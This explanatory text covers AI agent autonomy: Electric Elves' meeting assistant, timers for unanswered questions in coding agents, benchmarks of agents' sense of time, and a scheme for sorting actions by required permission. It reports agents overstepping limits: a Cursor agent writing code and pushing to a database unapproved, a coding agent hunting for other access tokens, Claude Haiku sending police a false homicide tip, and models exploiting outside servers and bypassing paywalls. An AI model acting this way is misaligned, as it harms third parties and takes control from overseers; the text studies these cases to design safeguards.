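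The agent, Friday, asked most often when postponing a meeting would be moderately disruptive, because the right choice was least clear then. When postponing would cause little disruption, Friday could decide alone because a mistake would do little harm, and when it would be very disruptive, Friday could be confident that it shouldn't postpone.

A simple rule can sometimes replace elaborate planning. The group also used its assistants to auction the speaker's slot at its research meetings, where the conditions were much the same each time. The researchers replaced the full calculation with three lines of code that gave the team leader until a certain time to choose a speaker and then let the agent choose. In three recorded auctions, the two versions closed the bidding at nearly the same time, differing by no more than about 6% of the time available. But across randomly generated problems with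 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70% of cases.

### Seven months of use

Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and their Friday assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes by itself. The assistants chose the speaker in five of the seven auctions. The team leader chose the other two speakers because of exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

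After the new version replaced the decision trees, none of the four failures happened again. Scerri and colleagues report that the remaining mistakes were usually minor, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Group members rarely emailed each other about delays because their assistants, called Friday, handled them. They also often relied on Friday to order lunch.

This is good evidence that the planned sequences fixed the worst faults, but weak evidence of how well they would work elsewhere. The users came from the group that built Friday, and some had designed it, so they understood what it was doing and had reasons to be patient with it. Nobody compared them with a group that had no assistants, or counted how often a user would have chosen the same delay. A large number of automatic delays could mean that Friday was useful, or that it had made delaying a meeting too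 easy.

Some users also changed their habits to suit the agent, although it was supposed to adapt to them. They began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting. A count of Friday's mistakes would not include the effort people put into preventing them. Users also felt they had less privacy, because Friday tracked their location and posted it on a web page. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a later look back at the project, lists privacy and the social norms of an office among its main lessons.

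The calculations were also limited by the assumption that a user who answered was always right. Someone replying on a phone while running to a meeting may well be wrong about when they will arrive. The calculations also treated each decision separately, but Scerri and colleagues point out that giving a person many decisions at once makes a prompt answer to any one of them less likely.

### What users could forbid

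Users often knew things that the designers' estimates left out, but few could have expressed them as probabilities and utilities. The researchers gave them a simpler tool for forbidding actions, or situations that Friday might otherwise bring about. Some users forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime. Others forbade it to act alone in certain situations. A user who was always willing to answer in their own office could require Friday to ask whenever they were there at meeting time.

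These prohibitions took priority over expected utility, so no expected benefit could outweigh them, whereas a big enough benefit could outweigh a large penalty. Friday ruled out every plan that had any chance of leading to a forbidden result. If a user forbade every available action in some situation, Friday treated the situation as forbidden too and avoided earlier steps that might lead there. Users could also require an action, but if a requirement conflicted with a prohibition, the prohibition took priority.

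The guarantee held only if Friday's information about the world was correct. For example, a rule for when the user is in the office can't help if the location sensor wrongly reports that they are somewhere else.

The researchers combined the users' rules into a set of ten and applied them to the meeting planner. The rules eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 possible situations and cut the time to calculate a plan by 28%, but left a huge number of possible strategies. No single user was able or willing to supply ten rules, so Friday still had to use its own judgement within the limits set by the prohibitions.

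### Acting unless someone objects

In another design, the agent announces an action and carries it out unless the person objects in time, as at level 6 of the ten-level scale. Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, works this way by default. It often proposes a detailed plan, waits thirty seconds for feedback, and then starts work, according to *Interactive Planning*, a page of Cognition's documentation. Users can change this setting or click a button to make Devin wait for approval.

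Silence during a veto period can be evidence that the person approves, but only if they were paying attention. Suppose a user would object to one plan in five. If they are at the screen and would object in time to 95% of the plans they dislike, thirty seconds of silence lowers the chance that a plan is unwelcome from 20% to about 1%. If they are at the screen only half the time, and even then read the plan fast enough to object only half the time, silence lowers the chance only to about 16%. At an ordinary reading speed, a person can read about 120 words in thirty seconds, fewer than a detailed plan with code excerpts usually contains.

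Devin's timer is still defensible for most work, because Devin usually goes on to propose a code change that people can read and reject. If the plan was wrong, they lose some time and money. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) describes a more selective rule, under which Devin waits for approval only when it is unsure of its plan. Cognition found that sessions with the highest confidence rating were twice as likely to end in an accepted change as those with the lowest. The ratings are therefore somewhat informative, but we can't tell from this ratio how often the most confident plans are wrong.

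The same kind of timer is dangerous before an action with wider effects. *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code without permission*, a bug report from early 2026, describes an agent in the code editor Cursor whose questions timed out unanswered. The agent was in a planning-only mode, but it went on to write the code and tried to push changes to a database. One user's report doesn't show how common the problem was.

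With a short timer, an agent can also mistake a user who is still thinking for one who is away. In *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), a user describes how Anthropic's coding agent asked which approach they preferred, then chose one itself after 60 seconds while they were still considering it. Someone who is still deciding is likely to answer soon, and leaving the program idle for another minute does little harm, so under the stopping rule the agent should have waited.

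Another Cursor user reports in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior and leaves the chat in a broken state* that questions timed out while they were typing an answer, and the program deleted what they had typed. If a person who is typing will finish in a minute on average, the numbers in the original worked example would justify waiting up to 100 minutes. A timer should therefore stop as soon as someone starts to type. It should also run longer when there are more questions. In *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a user describes getting up to ten at once, some of which required research.

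An agent that always waits for an answer can waste a whole night on a trivial question. Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* describes a Claude Code setting that lets users choose a time limit, such as ten minutes, or "never" for no limit. When the time runs out, the agent adopts whichever option is highlighted. This is safe only if that option is harmless, and an agent will usually highlight the option it ranks highest, which may not be harmless. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar 60-second timer. Aident's guide to turning it off, *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, recommends choosing harmless defaults before a long run and accepting that the agent may stop indefinitely at anything ambiguous.

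A user's silence when a 60-second timer runs out counts as consent only if they had already agreed to what the agent would do next. A user who set the timer before going to bed has made that decision for small questions that come up overnight, but one who doesn't know the timer exists has not. Relying on the earlier decision is fair only if the user knew what silence would mean and had a real chance to see the question and object. Any harm must also be small enough to accept when someone occasionally misses the message.

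A person who agrees to let an agent act without their answer agrees only for themselves. A researcher can let their agent, Friday, guess whether they will be late, but the colleagues whose meeting it cancels have not agreed to that. And if the action can't be undone, a person who returns an hour later can't correct the mistake. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking only after such an action as "notification rather than control".

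For these actions, an agent should treat silence as a refusal. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system of scientific agents in which users can authorise several kinds of decision in advance, but no setting lets the system approve a high-risk step or a request for permission by itself. The system saves the conversation and its work before it pauses for an answer, so a long wait does not erase them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends that an agent on a long task pause, notify the person by email or chat, and resume once they approve. The agent can often work on something else in the meantime.

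Agents also need a rule for late answers. In the Cursor report, the question stayed on the screen after the time-out and appeared to accept a reply, but the agent ignored it. The scientific system gives every question an identifier based on the decision and the choices offered. If the choices change while the person is away, the new question gets a new identifier, so an old answer can be recognized as being about different options. An agent that has already gone ahead should close the question, report what it did, and offer to undo it if it can.

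Even a clear refusal doesn't always stop the action. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) found four publicly available workflows, built with the automation tool n8n, that carried out the protected action after a person had clicked "Reject". Anyone who relies on a veto should test it with the timer running and check that the action does not happen.

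## Whether language-model agents keep track of time

An agent that should wait ten minutes for an answer has to know when ten minutes have passed. Ordinary software reads the computer's clock, which let Friday, the assistant in Electric Elves, time its questions to the minute, but a language model has no clock of its own.

### What a model can know about time

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces more of them. It does not run between calls. Whether a user replies after three seconds or three days, the model receives the same text in the same order. It has information about elapsed time only if the surrounding software adds a timestamp, it calls a tool that reads a clock, or it can infer the time from the text, for example from a log entry showing that a test took 40 seconds.

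Garikaparthi (2026) points out in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that models learn from training data how long many tasks take people, but can't observe their own speed. Generating the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 through an online service and 20 on a home computer, and nothing in the prompt indicates which applies.

Agents can use time cues in their own records to estimate how long they have worked. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents how long they had taken over runs they had just finished. With the record intact, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by only 7%. With timestamps and other time cues removed, it was off by a factor of 5.4, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 were off by a factor of about 2.6. Much of the error came from short exam questions, where the text offers few other hints about duration.

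### Four abilities

Suppose a user asks an agent at two o'clock for a briefing on a client they will phone at three. Knowing the time means knowing, partway through, that it is 2:40. Estimating how long work will take means predicting that checking the sales figures needs another 15 minutes. Changing plan as time runs out means dropping the appendix to finish those checks. Judging urgency means recognising that the user can't start the call without the first page but barely needs the appendix.

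An agent can have some of these abilities and lack the others. Software can give the agent the exact time, and records of earlier jobs can provide much of the estimate of how long a job will take. The agent has to change the plan itself, and often only the user knows how much a delay matters.

### Estimating and controlling working time

Garikaparthi asked models to predict how long they would take on each of 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarising a text. GPT-5's median estimate was six times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. GPT-5 correctly identified the slower task in only 2 of 11 pairs chosen so that the harder-sounding task was faster. GPT-4o reported that one job had taken 30 seconds when it had taken ten minutes. Newer models have superseded both GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

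AgentTime tests more recent models on 222 tasks, from exam questions to automated research. Each agent forecast how long it would need, then did the task in a separate session with no time limit. In further sessions, the researchers told it to work for the whole of a set period, from one minute to 60 hours. Each task had three such periods, the longest usually 16 times the shortest. The agents could check a clock at any time.

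| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too long | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Typical error in forecasts | 2.6× | 3.8× | 2.9× |
| Runs ending within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical error in following a requested time | 2.9× | 1.8× | 1.2× |
| Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9× | 5.0× | 12.1× |

An error of 2.9× means that an agent asked to work for ten minutes typically worked for either about 29 minutes or about three and a half minutes. Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task seemed to need, so it ran over on short requests and stopped early on long ones. It kept closer to the requested time on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. The difference between the models remained when the researchers ran Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's Codex and Astra in Anthropic's Claude Code, so the surrounding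 software explains little of it.

Astra followed requested times closely but was no better than Fable 5.1 at forecasting how long a task would take. An agent can keep to a set time just by checking the clock and stopping, but to forecast, it has to know how the work will go.

An agent also has to check the time early enough. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, Fable 5.1 in Codex reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the time. Its stated reason for checking was "so I can pace this against the 1.25-minute window". It answered after 15 minutes.

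An agent can finish on time without using the time well. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the records of 158 Astra runs and found that in 14, the agent had apparently finished and then issued a command to sleep. In 74 others, it re-checked earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. For all three agents, the score on nearly two-thirds of tasks was the same whether they were asked to work for the longest time or the shortest. Most users would rather get a finished answer early than have the agent wait, so a request for an hour's work should specify whether the agent may stop sooner.

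The study dates from October 2026, and newer versions have since replaced the models it tested. Each agent ran each task only once per requested time, at maximum reasoning effort. The large gap between models is more informative than any single percentage because it suggests that developers can train agents to follow a requested time.

### A negotiation against the clock

A deadline matters most when it should change what the agent does. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of language-model agents negotiate a job offer, one as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate. The agents had to agree on seven points, including salary, holiday and start date, and each had a private table showing what every option was worth to it. Some trades benefited both sides. Either agent could walk away and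 take another offer.

Each pair of agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. To imitate speech, the software deducted time for each message at 150 words a minute, and the agents were given this rate. In the control condition, they were given the total time only once, at the start. In the other condition, each message from the other side came with a note such as "137 seconds left". The main tests used GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, with 100 negotiations for each time limit.

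| Time limit | Deals when told the limit once | Deals when shown the time left |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| 300 seconds | 1 of 100 | 33 of 100 |
| 360 seconds | 11 of 100 | 56 of 100 |
| Total | 12 of 300 | 97 of 300 |

First offers were worth almost the same with and without the countdown, but agents that saw the time left were more likely to accept an offer. Their odds of accepting were 6.4 times as high, after controlling for the time limit and the value of the offer.

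The agents could negotiate well enough to reach a deal in 98% to 100% of cases when the limit was five to nine messages. A model can count the messages in its text, but it can't count seconds there unless someone adds them. The agents also had enough time under the time limits. Five messages of the average length in the control condition take about 186 seconds to speak, which leaves nearly a minute of even the shortest limit for generating them. This comparison is rough, because the agents may have written longer messages when only the number of messages was limited.

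In another test by Sehgal and colleagues, each message included the words "Deadline approaching" and an instruction to act with urgency, but no number. Agents closed more deals with this cue than with the countdown, so the lack of an exact figure can't fully explain the control result. The agents could make concessions under pressure, but they didn't reliably do so on their own when they knew only the total time.

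In May 2026, the researchers tested two more prompts on three models. One repeated the original time limit at every turn without giving the time left. The other told agents that before every reply they should estimate the time used from the number of words exchanged. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal. Each row has its own baseline because results drifted between batches.

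| Model and extra prompt | Limit stated once | With the extra prompt | Time left shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, limit repeated | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.1, told to track time | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1, limit repeated | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1, told to track time | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, limit repeated | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to track time | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

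Forgetting the deadline probably wasn't the agents' only problem, because repeating it never worked nearly as well as the countdown. The results are harder to interpret when agents were told to track time themselves. GPT-5.1 did better with its own estimates than with the countdown, so it could have roughly estimated the elapsed time in the original test, but it usually either didn't or didn't act on the estimate. The same instruction hurt GPT-5-mini. With the charge for speaking removed, it closed at least 95% of deals at every time limit in the control condition, but only 21% to 60% when told to track time.

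No single explanation fits all three models, and a prompt that helps one can harm another. The countdown produced a statistically clear improvement in only five of ten model configurations. Several of the other five closed so few deals under any condition that the test couldn't show whether time was the problem. Reasoning could also use up the available time. GPT-5 wrote about 1,800 tokens of reasoning before each message, and its negotiations lasted only two or three messages.

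The study has no human comparison group. A second, harder negotiation showed the same pattern but produced very few deals (at most 5% with the countdown). Newer models have replaced all those tested, including the ones in the May 2026 follow-up, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The comparison is easy to repeat with a new model.

### Noticing that information is out of date

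Time also matters when nobody has set a deadline. If a user asks about free parking spaces at noon and again at three, the agent should run a new search at three, but it shouldn't repeat a search for the radius of the Earth.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built TicToc, a test of whether an agent uses a tool to look again or answers from what it already has. It contains 1,864 conversations from 76 kinds of situation, each with a short, medium and long gap before the user's last question. These gaps averaged three seconds, three minutes and three hours for fast-changing information such as share prices, and three minutes, three days and three months for slow-changing information such as baggage rules. At least five people judged whether the agent should look again or answer, and the researchers kept only the 3,016 cases where the judgement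 was clear.

The score averages two rates: how often a model looked again when people wanted it to, and how often it answered directly when they preferred that. Guessing scores 50%. Without timestamps, the models couldn't tell how much time had passed, and the best of 18 scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Stating the elapsed time outright, as in "2 minutes passed", added at most four points.

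With timestamps, most models looked things up more often, whether or not people thought it necessary. They also used tools more in longer conversations, even when the time gap was about the same, so they may have treated the number of messages as a measure of time. The Qwen3 models mentioned timestamps in their reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases.

A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially but barely helped most other models. Further training on people's choices greatly improved five small models on kinds of situations they had not seen in training. TicToc tested models from 2025 or earlier, which newer ones have superseded. It also measures agreement with people's preferences, so it counts an unnecessary search as an error even if it takes a second and does no harm.

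Software, rather than the language model, can often decide when to search again. It can give each stored result an expiry time, such as one minute for a parking space and a month for baggage rules, and require a new search after that.

### Checking whether a deadline has passed

The simplest use of time is to compare two numbers. *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (Marín, 2025) tested small models, with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters, on questions such as whether a hazardous-materials team could still meet a 20-minute limit if the alert went out 25 minutes ago. The deadline had passed in four of the eight scenarios.

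Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3-mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered every question correctly when the wording was conversational. When Marín asked for a strict yes or no in a more structured format, scores fell to 62.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, 75% for Phi-3-mini and 37.5% for the DeepSeek-R1 model. Two other models, Jamba-1.5 and RWKV-6, recommended acting every time, even after the deadline. Training on 200 invented examples improved four of the five models in that part of the study by 12.5 to 37.5 percentage points, but Phi-3-mini's score fell from 75% to 50%.

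With eight scenarios, one answer is worth 12.5 points, so two of the four improvements each amount to a single extra correct answer. Marín also reports an overall accuracy of 0% for the models that always said yes, which is inconsistent because they should have got the four open deadlines right. Marín concludes that models can't learn to handle deadlines reliably by predicting text, but a test of eight questions on small, now superseded models is far too limited to establish that.

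The drop after rewording is still a good reason to do the comparison in code, which gives the same answer however the question is worded. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) also recommends code for simple deadlines and expiry times, although its own research is about teaching a model to use elapsed time.

### Judging how urgent something is

None of these studies directly tests whether an agent can judge how much a delay matters to its user. According to Sehgal and colleagues, *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) found that models shorten their replies when users say they are in a hurry, though the effect varies with the model and task difficulty. This result shows only that the models respond to stated urgency.

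The negotiation with the urgency cue has the same limit. The cue appeared at every turn, even when more than five minutes might be left, and agents that obeyed it were following an instruction rather than judging the situation. An agent told to "act with urgency" in every prompt may always rush.

An agent needs to know more than the time, because two jobs with the same deadline may differ greatly in what happens if it is missed. A late briefing may spoil a client call, while tidying the user's folders late does no harm. The agent can look for evidence in the calendar or in earlier messages, but for anything important it should hear from the user what depends on the deadline.

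### Giving an agent a clock, a deadline and a fallback

For the briefing due before a three o'clock call, a designer could proceed as follows.

1. Keep the clock and the deadline in ordinary software. The user needs a few minutes to read, so the software sets the cut-off at 2:50 and calculates the time left.
2. Show the agent the current time and the time left with every message and every tool result. A search may take several minutes, which would make an earlier figure out of date. The software should mark these figures as its own, so that text in an email or on a web page can't pass for the clock.
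3. Say what the deadline means. "Finish by 2:50, sooner if you can" is different from "work until 2:50". Say also which parts the user needs and which the agent can drop.
4. Plan from records of similar jobs rather than from the agent's forecast. If earlier briefings took between 15 and 35 minutes, the agent might save a usable first page by 2:20 before it adds anything.
5. When time is actually short, say what to do about it, such as "Five minutes left. Correct any errors and stop."
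6. Let the software carry out the fallback. At 2:50 it stops the agent and gives the user the latest saved version, with a note of what the agent has not checked. If another answer arrives later, the software doesn't act on it.

Software should trigger the fallback rather than rely on the agent to notice the time, because an agent that reasons for ten minutes without checking the clock will miss any cut-off in that time. Software should also run the timers for unanswered questions and for messages held under bounded deferral.

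### A test of whether the agent uses the clock

An agent may finish on time because the task was short, so finishing on time is weak evidence that the agent paid attention to the deadline. A better test keeps the task the same and changes only the time the agent sees.

| Time left on display | Actual time left | Behaviour of an agent that uses the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 50 minutes | Checks the figures and adds an appendix |
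| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | Finishes the first page and leaves out the appendix |
| None | 10 minutes | Works much as it would with any other deadline |
| 10 minutes | 50 minutes | Leaves out the appendix, though there is time for it |
| 50 minutes | 10 minutes | Starts the appendix, and the fallback takes over |

The rows with a false time are the most informative. Siavoshian and colleagues used this method on a small model they had trained to choose actions from a hidden time signal. The model was right in 93% of cases with the correct signal, 55% with no signal and 33% with signals shuffled between cases, so it was clearly using the signal. A version they trained to read the time as ordinary text was right in 99% of cases. Testers should try false times only where the agent's actions have no real effect.

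A tester needs roughly 90 to 100 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 70%.

A simulated clock helps testers tell poor judgement from slow hardware. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) puts agents through simulated office days in which every model turn counts as 30 seconds, however long it really takes. An agent that misses a deadline in this test has done things in the wrong order or misjudged what mattered. But counting every turn as the same length also hides the time that long reasoning takes, so testers should repeat the runs on a real clock and at the heaviest load they expect.

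Server load can greatly affect whether a model answers on time. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) raised the number of simultaneous requests to a small model from 8 to 56. The server's total output tripled, but the share of reasoned answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

Testers should score the action that ran, including the fallback, because measuring answer quality and punctuality separately can give a misleading estimate of an agent's benefit. Suppose an agent's answers improve on the fallback by 0.2 points on average and half arrive in time. Multiplying the average improvement by the on-time rate gives an estimated gain of 0.1 points per decision. But if the on-time answers are mostly easy cases that gain 0.05, and the late ones are hard cases that gain 0.35, the real gain is 0.025. Barazandeh and colleagues found this pattern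 when Claude Haiku 5.5 had 2.1 seconds to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples. Its late answers were worth about five times as much as its punctual ones, so multiplying the averages predicted about twice the actual benefit of reasoning.

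## Deciding what an agent may do without permission

An agent with good probability estimates and reliable timing can still do something nobody allowed. A good guess about what the user wants is a reason to offer help, but even a very accurate guess isn't permission to act.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an example adapted from the company's internal records. A coding agent hit an error because it lacked the access it needed. Instead of asking for it, the agent searched the computer's settings and files for other access tokens, which work like passwords. The agent was probably right about its user's goal, which was to get the task finished. But someone might have issued those tokens for a different job, and nobody had told the agent to use them.

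Sometimes even the user's agreement doesn't give an agent permission to act. Suppose an email assistant is 99% sure that its user would like a colleague's meeting moved to another day. Asking the user could remove the remaining doubt, but the assistant would still lack permission because the user has no right to move the colleague's meeting.

### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page had a police form for information about the case. The police said the tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators.

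According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had barred the model from buying anything, signing up for or logging in to a site, giving out personal details, or sending anything that could do damage. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

Anthropic had listed what the model must not do, which left it free to do everything else. Adding "no forms" to the list would have prevented this tip, but it would also have blocked harmless forms, such as a library's search box. This form was different because it sent a police force false information about a real death. A safer design for such a test would let the model submit forms only on copies of websites, where nobody receives them.

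Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and published its own report two days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The same report describes Claude models exploiting software flaws on outside servers and bypassing restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

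### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic trains its general-access models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which describes the values and behaviour it wants from them. *Claude's Constitution* holds uninstructed actions to a higher standard than instructed ones. It gives the example of a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted, and who is more to blame than one who does so on the client's instructions.

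Askell and Carlsmith want the model to avoid side effects that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. A model that notices other bugs while fixing one should point them out, but not necessarily fix them. The model should also be willing to accept a worse expected outcome in return for less variance, especially in unfamiliar situations. This departs from maximising expected utility. A cautious step that is sure to earn 5 points can be better than a gamble that earns 6 on average, if the gamble sometimes ends very badly.

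The model should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but Askell and Carlsmith consider it a fault to check in more than necessary on simple tasks. If the model has concerns, it should ideally raise them before it starts, like a surgeon who declines an operation rather than stopping halfway. A half-finished job can do more harm than finishing or never starting. When Anthropic itself asks the model to pause or stop, Anthropic wants it to comply and voice any disagreement, since stopping is rarely harmful.

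Askell and Carlsmith also consider a model that is in the middle of a task when it finds evidence of a massive fraud. They want it to raise concerns or decline to continue in nearly every such case, and to reserve independent action for overwhelming evidence and extremely high stakes. There may be an innocent explanation or an existing investigation that the model doesn't know about. Someone may have planted the evidence to provoke it into acting. Because many copies of a model run at once, the same mistake can happen in many conversations.

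OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, relies more on an agreed scope. In the September 2025 version, OpenAI asks its models to stay within the scope the user has accepted, even if that means leaving the task unfinished. A model that needs a wider scope, or isn't sure that a side effect such as a purchase is allowed, should check with the user first. OpenAI wants it to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking, group its requests for approval, and look for useful work to do while it waits.

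The two companies agree on most of this in practice. The main difference is that an agreed scope gives people something to check afterwards, while "would prohibit if asked" requires the model to guess what its user would forbid. If it guesses wrongly, it will go too far without noticing. A scope still leaves the model some guessing, because few users will write one that covers everything. Both texts describe how the developers hope their models will behave, and Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude's behaviour may not always match their text.

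### Sorting actions before the agent starts

A designer can reduce this guesswork by sorting each likely action in advance into one of four groups: act, act and report, ask first, or never act. The designer works through these questions in order.

1. **Does a rule forbid it, or would it need the consent of someone the user can't speak for?** If so, the agent never does it.
2. **Did the user delegate it?** An action counts as delegated if the user named it or if the task plainly can't be done without it. Otherwise, the agent asks first.
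3. **Can someone undo it completely, at little cost?** If not, the agent asks first, unless the user has already agreed to that particular action and its price.
4. **Does it reach beyond the user?** If it would take up much of other people's time, spend their money or expose their private information, the agent asks first. If it affects them slightly, the agent acts and reports. If it affects nobody else, the agent simply acts.
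5. **What does waiting for an answer lose?** If the loss is large, the agent looks for a smaller step that it may take now and that keeps the choice open.

An agent should consider the consequences of delay last, because urgency doesn't give it permission to act. If an action is irreversible and there will be no time to ask, people have to authorise it beforehand, as the US Air Force did when it let fighter jets pull themselves out of a dive.

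The "never" group works like the actions that users could forbid in Electric Elves, since no expected benefit can outweigh a prohibition.

Any action the designer didn't foresee should go under "ask first". This reverses the arrangement in the police case, where the model could do whatever the instructions had left out.

The designer should also sort actions by their effects, since one tool can do both harmless and serious things. Anthropic does this in its coding agent, Claude Code, which has an auto mode that replaces most requests for approval with an automatic check. If the agent joins several commands together, the check treats them as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the check evaluates what the script would do.

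Auto mode sorts actions in a similar way. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project without one, because the user can review and reverse those edits. A second language model, acting as a classifier, examines nearly everything else. Its default rules block actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, rely on untrusted code or services, or bypass review and affect other people's work.

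### Moving a training day

Suppose an office manager tells an agent, "Move the staff training day from the 12th to the 19th, and sort out the venue and the trainer." The training is for 24 people. The agent can read the manager's email and shared staff calendars, and it can write to people outside the company.

| Step | What decides it | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the booking emails and the venue's terms | It changes nothing and the task requires it | Act |
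| 2. Check the shared calendars for the 19th | Staff already share them for this purpose | Act |
| 3. Ask the venue and the trainer whether they are free | It takes a moment of their time and commits nobody | Act and report |
| 4. Place a free 48-hour hold on the room | It lapses by itself, and another group might take the room first | Act and report |
| 5. Cancel the 12th and lose a $400 deposit | Nobody can get the deposit back, and the manager may not know about it | Ask first |
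| 6. Confirm the trainer, who charges $150 for the change | The manager has not agreed to the fee | Ask first |
| 7. Email all 24 staff with the new date | Some will rearrange childcare or travel at once | Ask first |
| 8. Move two colleagues' client meetings that clash with the 19th | The manager can't speak for the colleagues or their clients | Never |
| 9. Look up dietary needs in personnel files | Staff gave that information for another purpose | Never |
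| 10. Update the shared calendar after the manager approves | It carries out a decision the manager has made | Act and report |

Step 8 shows most clearly why a good guess isn't enough for the agent to act without permission. The agent is almost certainly right that the manager wants everyone to attend. Even so, it can say who has a clash and let the two colleagues decide whether to approach their clients. It can solve the problem in step 9 by asking about dietary needs in the email to staff.

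Three of the ten steps need an answer from the manager, but the agent should interrupt only once. It could write that the room and the trainer are free on the 19th, that the change would cost a total of $550, and that two people have client meetings that day. It would attach the draft email and ask whether to go ahead. The manager could compare the total cost with the reason for changing the date. With three separate prompts, the manager would not see the total and might have stopped reading by the third.

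The agent should also get a hold on the 19th before it cancels the 12th, because otherwise the company could end up with no venue. While it waits for the manager's reply, it can prepare the calendar entry and find out whether the 26th would be cheaper. If the hold is about to expire, it can ask the venue for another day. It shouldn't treat the manager's silence as permission to cancel anything.

If the manager had written "it's fine to lose the deposit and pay up to $200 for the trainer", steps 5 and 6 in the table would change to "act and report". Steps 8 and 9 would stay the same, because the manager has no authority to give those permissions. If the trainer's fee turned out to be $300, the agent would have to ask again.

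For the last group, withholding access is more reliable than giving an instruction. An agent without access to the personnel files can't open them, however it interprets its instructions.

### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how much people allow an agent to do when they can choose. The company analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when users had to approve each action by default but could switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%.

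Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic attributes the difference to experienced users no longer approving each step, and instead watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. That fits the numbers, but so do other explanations Anthropic mentions. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more steering, and someone who approves every step has less reason to interrupt.

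The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The table lists the most common reasons, from a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or a correction | 32% |
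| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed their requirements | 5% |

Most of these interruptions look like ordinary steering. Some may have prevented damage, but the study doesn't measure how many. Watching an agent also helps only when its actions take long enough to stop. A user can halt an agent that is rewriting the wrong file, but an email is sent before the user can read it.

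Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. A language model classified the actions, and it tended to overestimate human involvement.

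A share of 0.8% still comes to about 8,000 actions in the sample, but it suggests that asking about irreversible actions needn't be a great burden. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would ask about four of them. The rate will be higher in some jobs, since nearly half of the sample was software work, where people can usually restore an earlier version. For example, an agent that answers customers' emails does something irreversible every time it replies.

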